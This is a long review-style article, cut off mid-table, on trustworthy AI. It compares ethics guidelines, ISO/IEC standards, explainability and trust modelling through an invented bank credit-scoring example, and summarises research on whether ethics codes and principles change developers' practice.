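# Four approaches to trustworthy AI (ethics guidelines, technical standards, explainability and trust models) and what they show about deployed systems

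## What it means for an AI system to deserve trust

Trustworthy AI refers to artificial intelligence systems that people have good reason to trust, and to the research, policy and standards work that aims to produce them. Banks use AI systems to judge loan applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and software companies let them write and run code with little supervision. Most people who depend on these systems cannot inspect them, and even the engineers who train a large model often cannot tell why it gave a particular output. Both groups need other evidence that the system will do what it should.

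Four bodies of work try to address what makes an AI system deserve trust. Ethics guidelines set out values for developers to follow. Technical standards set requirements that an assessor can check. Explainability research looks for the reasons behind a model's outputs. Trust modelling comes from the study of multi-agent systems, in which many programs or people interact. It uses a record of past behaviour to compute how far one party should rely on another. The four approaches developed in different professions, and their practitioners do not always mean the same thing by "trust".

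In an invented example, a bank's model gives each loan applicant a predicted risk of default (failing to repay) between 0 and 1, and flags those with a high predicted risk as likely to default. A loan officer sees the flag and decides whether to lend. Groups A and B, which might differ by age or neighbourhood, each have 1,000 applicants. If the bank lent to everyone, 400 people in group A and 200 in group B would default. A real bank could not know this, because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The average predicted risk is 0.30, which matches the overall default rate of 600 in 2,000.

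That match shows very little, because a model that gave every applicant a predicted risk of 0.30 would have the same average and be useless for telling applicants apart. It would also understate the average risk in group A, where the true rate is 0.40, and overstate it in group B, where the true rate is 0.20.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude in which a person or agent accepts being vulnerable to what another will do. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify trust in a system, whether or not anyone trusts it. Reliance means acting on a system's output or handing it a task, with or without trust.

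People can trust a technology more or less than it deserves, as two cases from medicine show. From the late 1950s, doctors in many countries prescribed the sedative thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness. Trust in the drug was high, but it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Many British parents refused the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine after a 1998 paper, since retracted, suggested a link with autism, although the vaccine's safety had not changed. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, list both among the controversies that commentators blamed for a loss of public trust in science. They add that the usual remedy, giving better information to a supposedly ignorant public, has fallen out of favour because people weigh scientific claims against their own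 experience and values.

People can also rely on a system without trusting it. Toreini and colleagues note that people may use an AI service they do not fully trust if they see no alternative. The bank's officer may doubt the model and still follow its flags because the bank's policy requires it. The applicant has even less say. She has not given the model a task and may not know it exists, yet its output can lead the bank to refuse her the loan. Heavy use of a system is therefore poor evidence that its users trust it, and even weaker evidence that it deserves their trust.

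### A model of trust between people

Much of the writing on trust in AI borrows from a model of trust in the workplace. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the trusting party, even if the trusting party cannot monitor or control them. Under this definition, trust is the willingness to take a risk, which is separate from actually taking it.

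Three perceived characteristics of the other party contribute to that willingness. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular domain. An analyst may be excellent with data but poor with customers, so trust in the analyst for one task should not extend to the other. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants to do good to the trusting party, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. A firm that consistently pursued profit at all costs would lack integrity in this sense unless the trusting party accepted that principle.

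Mayer and colleagues use the example of an employee choosing a mentor to illustrate how the three factors combine. A mentor with skill and integrity but no attachment to the employee might report mistakes the employee confessed, because doing so would benefit the company. A kind but incompetent mentor might tell the wrong person and damage the employee's career. A fourth factor, the propensity to trust, is a trait of the person deciding whether to trust, and it explains why two people with the same information about someone can trust them to different degrees.

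The model describes how trust arises but not when it is justified, because it includes the three characteristics only as perceptions. The outcomes of taking a risk can correct the perceptions that led to it. At the bank this works only partly, because the officer eventually sees which approved applicants default but never learns which refused applicants would have repaid.

Mayer and colleagues also argue that predictability is not the same as trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, so employees keep bad news to themselves. Outside controls can also make good behaviour predictable, but people who cooperate under such controls may be unwilling to make themselves vulnerable once the controls are removed. The same concern applies to AI systems, whose good conduct often depends on filters, monitoring and human review around the model.

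### Can anyone trust a machine?

The 1995 definition covers only parties whom the trusting person perceives to act "with volition", or by their own will. Ability is easy enough to attribute to a credit model, but benevolence and integrity seem to belong to the bank. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to trust the model itself.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. On his account, trust has five components. Three of them are that the trusting party is confident the other will do something, believes the other is competent to do it, and is vulnerable to what the other does. AI can satisfy these. The other two are that the trusted party could betray the trust and acts from a suitable motive, either goodwill or a sense of what one ought to do. Ryan thinks AI fails both because it feels nothing and cannot bear moral responsibility.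 Some theorists drop these two components and treat trust as a rational prediction from past performance, but Ryan considers that only reliance. He borrows the case of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well solely because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on his conduct but don't trust him, so if it changed he would disappoint them without betraying them, just as a broken lift disappoints an office worker.

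Ryan's worry is partly practical, because calling the technology trustworthy may let the people who build and deploy it escape responsibility for what it does. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2024) quote him in *Keep Trusting* but defend the idea. They argue that trustworthiness in an AI system need not copy trustworthiness in a person and can combine reliability with features such as fairness and transparency.

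By contrast, Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a form of trust that doesn't require the trusted thing to have motives. To trust something in this way is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but doesn't trust it, and so tests each step. On firm ground, the same walker can think about other things. Climbers trust a rope in this way, and office workers trust an online calendar when they follow it without question. Nguyen agrees with Ryan that the possibility of betrayal is the sign of trust, but explains it differently, arguing that we make such objects part of our own functioning and so feel betrayed when they fail, much as we do when our memory fails.

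Nguyen rejects the objection that trust in an object is really trust in its makers. A climber with an old rope wants to know whether this rope will still hold after its particular history of use, and cannot learn that from the manufacturer's good intentions. The same reasoning applies well to machine-learning systems, since their makers often do not understand how they work. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, points out another problem with the narrow view of trust. If people cannot properly trust machines, it becomes hard to say that they distrust them.

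The two views are closer than they first appear. Nguyen offers the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside trust in persons, and does not morally blame ropes. Ryan allows that reliance on AI can be sensible. An officer who has stopped opening the files behind the model's flags has the attitude Nguyen describes, whether or not we call it trust, and mistakes then go unnoticed. Ryan's point about responsibility also holds, because the bank remains answerable for a wrongful refusal however much its officers trust the model. On either view, we still need evidence about how the system performs.

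### Whose expectations, and who verifies them

Standards writers have mostly avoided the philosophical questions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a vocabulary, *Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC TS 5723, 2022), which defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The definition applies to organisations, products, services and data. According to its notes, the relevant characteristics vary with the context, and verifiability includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence.

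The notes give fifteen example characteristics, including accuracy, privacy, robustness, safety and transparency. They don't include fairness, which a bank's applicants might well put first, but the list is open. Integrity is included, but in a different sense from Mayer and colleagues' use of the word. For data it means that nobody has altered them without authority, and for systems it means accuracy and completeness. An engineer and a psychologist could therefore agree that a system has integrity but mean unrelated things. The list has no counterpart to benevolence.

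The definition does not rank stakeholders. The bank's managers expect few defaults, a creditworthy applicant expects a loan, and a regulator expects compliance with the law. Members of group B may expect the model not to attribute group A's risk to them. A stricter cut-off for flags could satisfy the managers but wrongly flag more creditworthy applicants. Somebody with authority therefore has to decide which expectations count before a system can meet "stakeholders' expectations". Tying trustworthiness to expectations is also odd, because a firm could make its system more trustworthy by this definition just by teaching its customers to expect less.

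The definition also leaves open who does the checking. It could be the developer, a customer, a paid auditor or a public authority, each with different access and incentives. What they check matters too. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page of the joint committee for AI standards, collects the official definitions of verification and validation, which outsiders often confuse. Verification confirms that a product conforms to its specification, while validation confirms that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Suppose the bank's specification demanded only that the average predicted risk equal the overall default rate. The model that gives everyone 0.30 would pass verification but fail validation, because officers need to tell applicants apart.

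Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) adopt the ISO/IEC definition in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* and find the same gap in measurement. They argue that test scores alone are an incomplete basis for judging trustworthiness, while governance frameworks typically prescribe no common set of metrics for the different kinds of AI system. Someone therefore still has to decide how to measure whether a system meets expectations.

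### Four approaches and one inference

| Approach | What it examines | Who produces it | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics guidelines | Values | Governments, companies, professional bodies | Developers act on the values |
| Technical standards | Mainly organisational processes | Standards bodies such as ISO and IEC | An assessor finds the requirements met |
| Explainability | Single outputs | Machine-learning researchers | The explanation is accurate and people can use it |
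| Trust models | Records of behaviour | Researchers in multi-agent systems | The estimate predicts later behaviour |

All four approaches invite an inference of the same form: because evidence E holds, relying on system S for task T in setting K is justified. S is the whole deployed system, including the officer and the bank's software as well as the model. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) warns that evaluators tend to concentrate on models and so risk missing failures that arise in the wider system of people and institutions. T is needed because ability is specific to a domain. *Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde and colleagues, 2024) accordingly defines trust relative to a task, so that one agent trusts another with respect to a task if it can verify that the other is able to carry it out. K covers the conditions of use, which matter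 because a model that sorts applicants well in a stable economy may sort them badly in a recession.

At the bank, the evidence from ethics guidelines would be that the board has adopted a principle of fairness. That justifies relying on the flags only if the principle changed what the developers built. A certificate might show that the bank manages its AI projects according to a standard, which justifies reliance only if sound management produces a sound model. An explanation might attribute a particular refusal mostly to the applicant's existing debts, which helps only if debt really drove the output and was a good reason for it. According to a note in the ISO/IEC definition of explainability, reproduced by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, an explanation answers "Why?" without arguing that the decision was the best one. A trust model would start from two years of predictions and repayments and assume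 that next year's applicants and the model's behaviour will resemble the past. *Trusted AI and the Contribution of Trust Modeling in Multiagent Systems* (Cohen, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2019) recommends this approach to the wider AI field. Even a sound inference justifies reliance only in general. Appropriate reliance, which means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong, also requires an officer who can tell the cases apart.

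In one sense the approaches answer different questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the others. Guidelines address what the bank should care about, standards address how it should organise its work, explanations address why one applicant received a flag, and trust models address how often the flags have proved right. Singh (2018) makes a similar distinction between "trusted AI", which concerns what people require of artificial agents, and "AI trust", which concerns how agents judge one another.

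Different kinds of evidence compete when the bank offers one in place of another. Money spent on certification can't be spent on following up loans, and a manager may present the certificate as if it made follow-up unnecessary. The evidence can also conflict. Two years of repayments may show that the flags predict default well, while explanations show that they depend heavily on an applicant's postcode. Whether the officer should keep relying on the flags then depends on whether task T is to predict defaults or to decide fairly who gets a loan.

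## Ethics guidelines: what they ask and whether they change practice

Ethics guidelines consist mostly of principles, which are general statements of values such as fairness that don't include a test. A requirement is specific enough for an assessor to determine whether a system or organisation meets it. Somebody has to turn a principle of fairness into requirements before it can change what a bank builds.

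### From four principles to a checklist

The European Union took this translation further than most. In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines and policy recommendations (Smuha, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). The group published draft guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text in April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust.

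The group began with four principles based on fundamental rights in EU law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a decision). It then developed seven "key requirements" from these principles, though not by strict deduction. PANELFIT's *Guidelines AI* (2022) quotes the group's wording for the first requirement, that AI systems should support human decision-making "as prescribed by the principle of respect for human autonomy". The group also names a related principle for each of the other requirements, but does not show why the principle leads to that requirement and no other.

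| Requirement | Related principle | What it could mean at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Autonomy | The officer can overrule a flag and has time to read the file |
| Technical robustness and safety | Prevention of harm | Predictions stay accurate in a recession, and officers can work without the model if it fails |
| Privacy and data governance | Prevention of harm | The bank collects only the data it needs and limits who sees them |
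| Transparency | Explicability | Applicants know that a model assessed them and get a reason they can understand |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Creditworthy people in one group do not face more wrongful flags than those in another |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Fairness, prevention of harm | The bank looks at whether refusals pile up in poorer neighbourhoods |
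| Accountability | Fairness | An auditor can inspect the model, and a wrongly refused applicant can get redress |

The seven "requirements" are still closer to principles. For example, the Commission lists three approaches to oversight: human-in-the-loop, where a person can intervene in each decision; human-on-the-loop, where a person monitors the system as it runs; and human-in-command, where a person decides whether and how to use the system at all. An officer who reviews every flag, a supervisor who checks monthly totals and a board that can withdraw the model would each count as oversight, but they give an applicant very different protection.

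The last step is a checklist, and the expert group tried out a first version in the second half of 2019. Over 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The AI HLEG's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) describes fifty in-depth interviews with companies as part of the feedback. In the final list, the group asks developers, among other things, whether they have a procedure for avoiding unfair bias, which definition of fairness they use, whether they consulted the affected communities about it, and whether they measure the result.

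These questions are specific enough for the bank to answer, but they are about whether the bank has done certain kinds of work rather than whether its model treats applicants fairly. A bank could truthfully answer yes to all of them even if its model wrongly flagged far more people in one group, as long as the bank's own definition of fairness allowed that.

ALTAI is also a self-assessment. In the web version, some questions only collect a description of the system, others feed into a list of recommendations, and others let the organisation rate itself. The Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI* says that the results are confidential and available only to the user. Confidentiality probably encourages more honest answers, but it also means that an applicant refused by a bank learns nothing from the bank's assessment unless the bank publishes it.

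### The same words in other documents

Governments back two other sets of principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The OECD also makes five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and skills. The 2024 revision gave more attention to misinformation and to people's ability to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves badly.

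The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021, is much broader. It contains four values, ten principles and a long list of policy areas, including education, culture and the environment. It also states that nobody should use AI for social scoring (rating people on their general conduct) or mass surveillance. Neither text is legally binding. Both include fairness, but neither gives the bank a limit for the difference between groups A and B.

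Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined whether this overlap reflects global agreement on what ethical AI is. Until 23 April 2019, they searched four web pages that collect links to guidelines, ran six keyword searches on Google, and followed references from one document to the next. They found 84 documents in five languages. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, and two then sorted the tags into eleven principles.

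| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the things the documents meant |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Disclosing source code, data use or limitations; explaining decisions |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Avoiding bias; a right to appeal; fair access to AI and its benefits |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Security; preventing discrimination or bodily harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | Legal liability; acting with integrity; whistleblowing |
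| Privacy | 47 | Data protection; data security |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | Well-being; prosperity; benefits for customers or for humanity |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Consent; free expression; freedom from manipulation |
| Trust | 28 | Trustworthy developers; customers' trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | Lower energy use; protecting ecosystems |
| Dignity | 13 | Respect for human rights; no hidden dealings with machines |
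| Solidarity | 6 | A social safety net; sharing the gains from AI |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, though five appeared in more than half. Jobin and colleagues call this an emerging convergence, but they found that issuers disagreed about what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it concerned and how to achieve it. Companies mostly proposed technical solutions for transparency, while data protection offices and non-profits proposed audits. Private companies referred to discrimination much less often than to fairness or bias. Few documents defined responsibility, and those that assigned it variously named developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Some issuers wanted to build public trust in AI, while one warned against excessive trust.

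The counts record only whether a document mentions an idea, and some categories are broad. "Justice and fairness" covers equality, consistency, accessibility and redress, so a bank that promised customers a complaints line and a bank that promised equal error rates could both be counted among the 68 documents. The sample is also weighted towards rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom issued 34 of the documents, and no African or South American country issued one on its own.

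### When fairness needs the data that privacy withholds

Jobin and colleagues describe a conflict the bank would face early on. Developers need large, diverse datasets to find and remove bias, but protecting people's privacy and autonomy means giving them more control over their data.

Suppose the bank runs a trial in which it lends to all 2,000 applicants and ignores the flags. Of these, 1,400 repay, 600 of them in group A and 800 in group B. The model had flagged 210 of the 1,400 as likely to default, an error rate of 15 per cent. Those 210 people could be 90 from group A and 120 from group B, which is 15 per cent of each. They could also be 180 from group A and 30 from group B, which is 30 per cent of group A and less than 4 per cent of group B. The bank cannot tell which is the case without knowing who belongs to which group.

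The bank already has the information it needs if the groups differ by age or neighbourhood, but it may have no record of applicants' ethnicity or religion, and creating one would expose them to leaks and misuse. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) lists limits on collecting and using demographic data among the difficulties that practitioners in finance report. A model that leaves out group membership can still treat groups differently, because postcode or spending habits can stand in for it.

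The seven requirements include privacy and non-discrimination, and the expert group does not rank them. The group writes that "there is no fixed solution" to tensions between its principles and recommends "methods of accountable deliberation", in a passage reprinted by the web guide *Consider tensions and absolute rights*. This may be all that a general document can offer. The bank might ask an outside body to hold the group data and return only totals. That would reduce the risk to applicants but not remove it, and a person at the bank would still have to decide whether the check justified the remaining risk. Two banks could reach different decisions and cite the same guidelines in support.

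### The comparison with medicine

The four EU principles resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. The medical principles have had a real influence on doctors, but Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that the resemblance is no reason to expect the same of the EU principles, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

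Much has changed since he wrote, and the review by Deng and colleagues makes it possible to test each premise. They read 161 studies of "responsible AI", the industry's usual name for work on fairness, explainability, privacy, safety and similar concerns. The studies were published between 2019 and August 2025, and in each, researchers interviewed, surveyed or otherwise worked with people in industry. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company sells AI products and released one of the fairness toolkits in question, though they report the industry's failings plainly.

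**Common aims and fiduciary duties.** Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and they have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent duty to the people their systems affect. When a bank uses a model to assess loan applications, the bank wants profit, the applicant wants a loan, and the company that built the model owes its main duty to its shareholders. Mittelstadt considers the objection that hospitals also have budgets and that private firms develop drugs. He replies that strict regulation keeps those pressures from overriding patients' interests. His first premise therefore depends partly on his fourth, since better law could partly make up for the lack of shared aims.

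Deng and colleagues found reports in more than 120 of 161 studies that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other development work. Teams are short of staff, work to product managers' deadlines, and meet resistance from leaders when a fairness check would delay a launch.

**Professional history and norms.** Medical ethics developed over centuries, often in response to disasters. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study of untreated syphilis. Doctors therefore have a detailed account of what a good doctor does. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines, may never see the people their systems affect, and work in teams so large that nobody can trace a failure to one person.

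Company support for AI ethics work has improved. Early studies describe individual enthusiasts who found biases "by happenstance". Since 2023, researchers have found dedicated jobs, such as ethics specialists and responsible AI engineers, and companies where good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Yet more than 120 studies report that people with these duties lack the expertise or training to carry them out. There is not yet a shared idea of what competent work in these jobs involves.

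Medicine has proven methods for translating principles into practice. Mittelstadt points out that doctors rarely consult high-level principles at the bedside. They follow hospital policies and precedents, which ethics committees, professional boards and licensing bodies have refined over time. AI has no equivalent system, and its principles rest on essentially contested concepts, such as fairness and dignity, which reasonable people interpret in conflicting ways. Each step from a principle to a norm to a design requirement therefore involves a new choice, which agreement on the principle does not justify.

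Many tools now exist. Before 2022 many practitioners had never heard of the fairness toolkits that researchers showed them, but since 2023 many have used them routinely. Deng and colleagues also found frequent misuse. Some practitioners tried to remove bias against women by deleting the column for sex. Others ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them and picked the results that made their model look fair. More than 100 studies report that guidelines and tools remain too abstract for practitioners' work. Mittelstadt's premise also refers to "proven" methods, and although there is plenty of evidence that companies use these methods, there is very little that the methods improve systems. Only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment.

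**Legal and professional accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and the patient can sue. Professional bodies for computing can expel a member, but that person can still work in the field. In 2019 the main legal constraint on AI developers was data protection law.

This premise is now the most dated, because the EU has since adopted the AI Act, which attaches legal duties to high-risk uses such as credit scoring. Deng and colleagues found that companies created roles and budgets for responsible AI even in anticipation of regulation. Individual developers, however, still have no equivalent of a medical board to answer to. Laws also don't always change daily work. In studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare, where anti-discrimination and privacy law already applied, organisations often formally required fairness testing but didn't provide the support or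 expert staff to do it. A bank with such a policy could cite it in an audit even if the testing depended on which staff had spare time.

The argument is weaker on the fourth premise and somewhat weaker on the second, but it largely holds. Its conclusion is also modest, since Mittelstadt claims only that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI, and he acknowledges that they did not guarantee ethical medicine either. The comparison does not show how much the principles contributed to medicine's success, because licensing boards and malpractice courts may be responsible for most of it. That fits his proposals, which include licensing the developers of high-risk systems, supporting case studies of AI products in commercial use, and holding organisations as well as individuals to ethical standards.

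### Does reading a code change a decision?

If principles influence developers directly, developers who have just read some should make different decisions from those who have not. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this experimentally in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computing. The code is closely related to AI guidelines but covers software in general.

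The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and they saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. All then responded to 11 short scenarios about matters such as collecting user data, honesty to customers and taking code home. The researchers adapted most of the scenarios from real dilemmas on an online forum for programmers. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

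McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any scenario between participants who had seen the code of ethics and those who had not, whether students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected an official test and reduced the car's pollution only during the test. In the published counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

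This is decent evidence against a large effect, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. With about 50 professionals in each group and opinion evenly split, a standard comparison would have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 27 percentage points or more. The control group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general ethical reminder. Participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work.

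Mittelstadt cites both the experiment and a meta-analysis of professional codes in general. The meta-analysis found that the mere existence of a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. McNamara and colleagues review earlier experiments outside computing, which gave mixed results, with several finding fewer unethical decisions when a code was present.

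An unplanned comparison may be more useful to people writing guidelines. Nineteen of the students recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them would write the cheating software. Students who did not mention the story were significantly more willing to write it. The comparison was not randomised, so the students who knew the story may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a vivid case might influence decisions more than a general rule, which would fit how medical ethics grew out of particular scandals.

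### Ethics washing and the defence of principles

Some critics think guidelines do harm. They object to "ethics washing", which means adopting ethical commitments for show without changing priorities or practice. According to Mittelstadt, a developer gives up nothing by signing a vague code and can improve its reputation immediately. Signing can also give policymakers a reason not to regulate.

Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher on the EU expert group who dismissed the idea of trustworthy AI, accused the group's own guidelines of ethics washing. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and social scoring. He wrote in 2019 that members from industry objected to the term, and that the red lines became only "critical concerns" in the final text.

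The guidelines were softened, but they did not keep regulation away for long. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, and the Act bans some forms of social scoring. The charge fits individual companies better. Deng and colleagues cite studies of firms that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, and they warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator without changing its products. They compare this with the growth of personnel departments after American anti-discrimination law. Courts came to treat the departments' procedures as evidence of good conduct, even at firms where little had changed.

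Elizabeth Seger's *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) distinguishes two roles for principles. Seger accepts that they are a poor starting point for developers to derive rules from, for much the reasons Mittelstadt gives. But she argues that principles can also influence a field's culture, by shaping what it regards as normal and what its members expect of one another, even if nobody derives a rule from them. On this view, an experiment in which people read a code for a few minutes does not test for that influence.

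Some evidence supports the second role. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners in the United States and the United Kingdom often first became aware of responsible AI through company policies and public debate, and several studies of Australian practitioners trace their awareness to the government's AI ethics principles. But cultural influence is slow, diffuse and hard to separate from the influence of laws, scandals and customers' demands, all of which grew over the same years. European practitioners, for example, mostly credited their awareness to data protection law. Awareness is also a weak outcome. Deng and colleagues distinguish it from knowing how to do the work and being willing to put the work ahead of speed or accuracy, and progress on those two has been much slower.

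Seger's defence therefore supports principles as a contribution to the profession, but it weakens what a bank can claim by adopting them. If a fairness principle is valuable because it shapes what a whole field expects over a decade, then an applicant can learn almost nothing from the board's adoption of one about the model that has just assessed her.

### One gap or several

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue that people work out what a principle means as they deal with particular data, users and technical problems, rather than starting with a finished principle that they then apply well or badly. They dispute the view, shared by Mittelstadt, Deng and most of the researchers whom Deng reviews, that principles and practice are separate and the task is to close the gap between them.

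To study this, they chose AI systems against human trafficking, a field where indifference and profit could not easily explain the failures because nearly everyone wants to reduce exploitation. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they interviewed 14 people involved in these systems, including police, researchers, charities and companies. The interviewees still understood the same ethical words very differently. At an organisation that runs a chatbot for possible victims, privacy meant protecting users from an abuser who might be looking over their shoulder, so the designers left out user accounts, did not collect internet addresses and added a quick-exit button. For an investigator who searches the dark web, privacy meant keeping the data already in hand secure and lawful, and linking as much personal data as possible was the way to find victims.

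A shared aim did not produce agreement about what to build, which complicates Mittelstadt's first premise. Giving AI developers a common purpose, even if it were possible, might achieve less than the comparison with medicine suggests.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points at which an ethical concern can disappear. First, people may not notice it. When interviewers asked one data analyst whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, the analyst had little to add. Second, people may notice the concern but give something else priority, as in a company where revenue came first. Third, they may lack the means to act on it, like a researcher who wanted to work with the intended users of a forced-labour tool but had neither the money nor the contacts. Fourth, they may build their answer into a system that nobody deploys or maintains. Several such tools remained prototypes or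 ended when staff left.

The evidence is narrow. Fourteen people described their own work in a specialised field, and the researchers did not observe any system in use or interview any survivors. Some of the dispute may also be about wording, since the four places where concerns get lost seem to describe the same gap in more detail. The paper's title disputes "the principle-practice gap", while the text makes the more careful claim that there is no *single* gap with a single cause.

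The more careful version matters in practice because each kind of loss needs a different remedy. The bank could have the same fairness principle on its website in four different cases. Nobody may have thought to ask whether the model wrongly flags more people in group A, in which case ethics training or a conversation with refused applicants could help. An analyst may have asked, but a manager decided that the launch date mattered more. Training would then be wasted, and the bank should instead make the manager record the decision and the reasons for it. The analyst may have the manager's support but no data on group membership and no authority to obtain them. Or the model may have passed the test once, but the bank never repeated it after the supplier updated the model.

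## International technical standards: what conformity shows

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets rules or guidelines for a product or activity. For example, under EN 1078, the European standard for bicycle helmets, a laboratory puts a metal head inside a helmet and drops both onto an anvil at a set speed. The helmet fails if the head's deceleration exceeds 250 times the acceleration of gravity. A cyclist who finds "EN 1078" printed inside a helmet therefore learns something about how that design performs in a crash.

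ISO and IEC have published dozens of AI standards since 2018, but the main ones contain no equivalent of the helmet limit to give a loan applicant similar reassurance. ISO/IEC 42001, the one companies are certified against, is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation works and not for what its product does.

### How a committee writes a standard

The committee responsible is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, usually shortened to SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution and the American National Standards Institute. Participating members must vote on drafts, while observers can follow the work without having to vote.

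SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018 and has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO listed 6 published standards and 31 participating members. *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (Diab, 2024) reports 20 publications and 37 participating members in October 2023. By September 2025 the committee had published 40 documents, was working on another 61, and had 49 participating members, 26 observers and more than 800 experts (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *SC 42 Business Plan 2025*, 2025).

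A standard begins as a proposal. The committee's participating members must support it, and at least five of them must nominate experts. A working group then writes the drafts. Its experts act independently, not as national delegates, according to ISO. The wider committee usually comments on a draft, although Standards Norway notes that committees can now skip this stage. All of ISO's national members then have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. A final yes-or-no vote follows under the same rule.

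This procedure probably helps explain why the texts contain so few numbers. A limit on how far refusal rates may differ between groups would have to suit countries with different discrimination laws and banks with different customers. A requirement that every bank assess those differences is much easier to agree on.

Some participants have more influence than others. The American body runs the committee's secretariat, and an American has chaired it from the start. People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports a claim by China's market regulator that the country has led 29 foundational AI standards, on subjects including trustworthiness, and 49 for particular sectors. Leading a standard usually means proposing it or supplying its editor, which gives a country influence over the first draft but no control over the vote. ISO lists Consumers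 International and the European Trade Union Confederation among the liaisons to SC 42. Liaisons can comment on drafts but cannot vote.

Developing standards is also slow. According to the committee history published by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management standard in October 2019 and approved the project plan a year later. ChatGPT appeared before the standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that the typical development cycle is "not fit for purpose for what AI needs", according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*.

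### Four kinds of document

Three types of ISO document are relevant here. An International Standard has been through the full procedure. A Technical Specification (TS) covers a subject that is still developing, or for which members cannot yet agree on a full standard. According to ISO, a Technical Report (TR) only provides information, such as a survey of the state of the art.

Some International Standards contain requirements, and others contain only recommendations. The wording shows which, because ISO uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, contains only recommendations, so a bank can follow it but cannot sensibly claim to be certified against it.

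| Kind | Examples | What they contain | What they leave to the bank |
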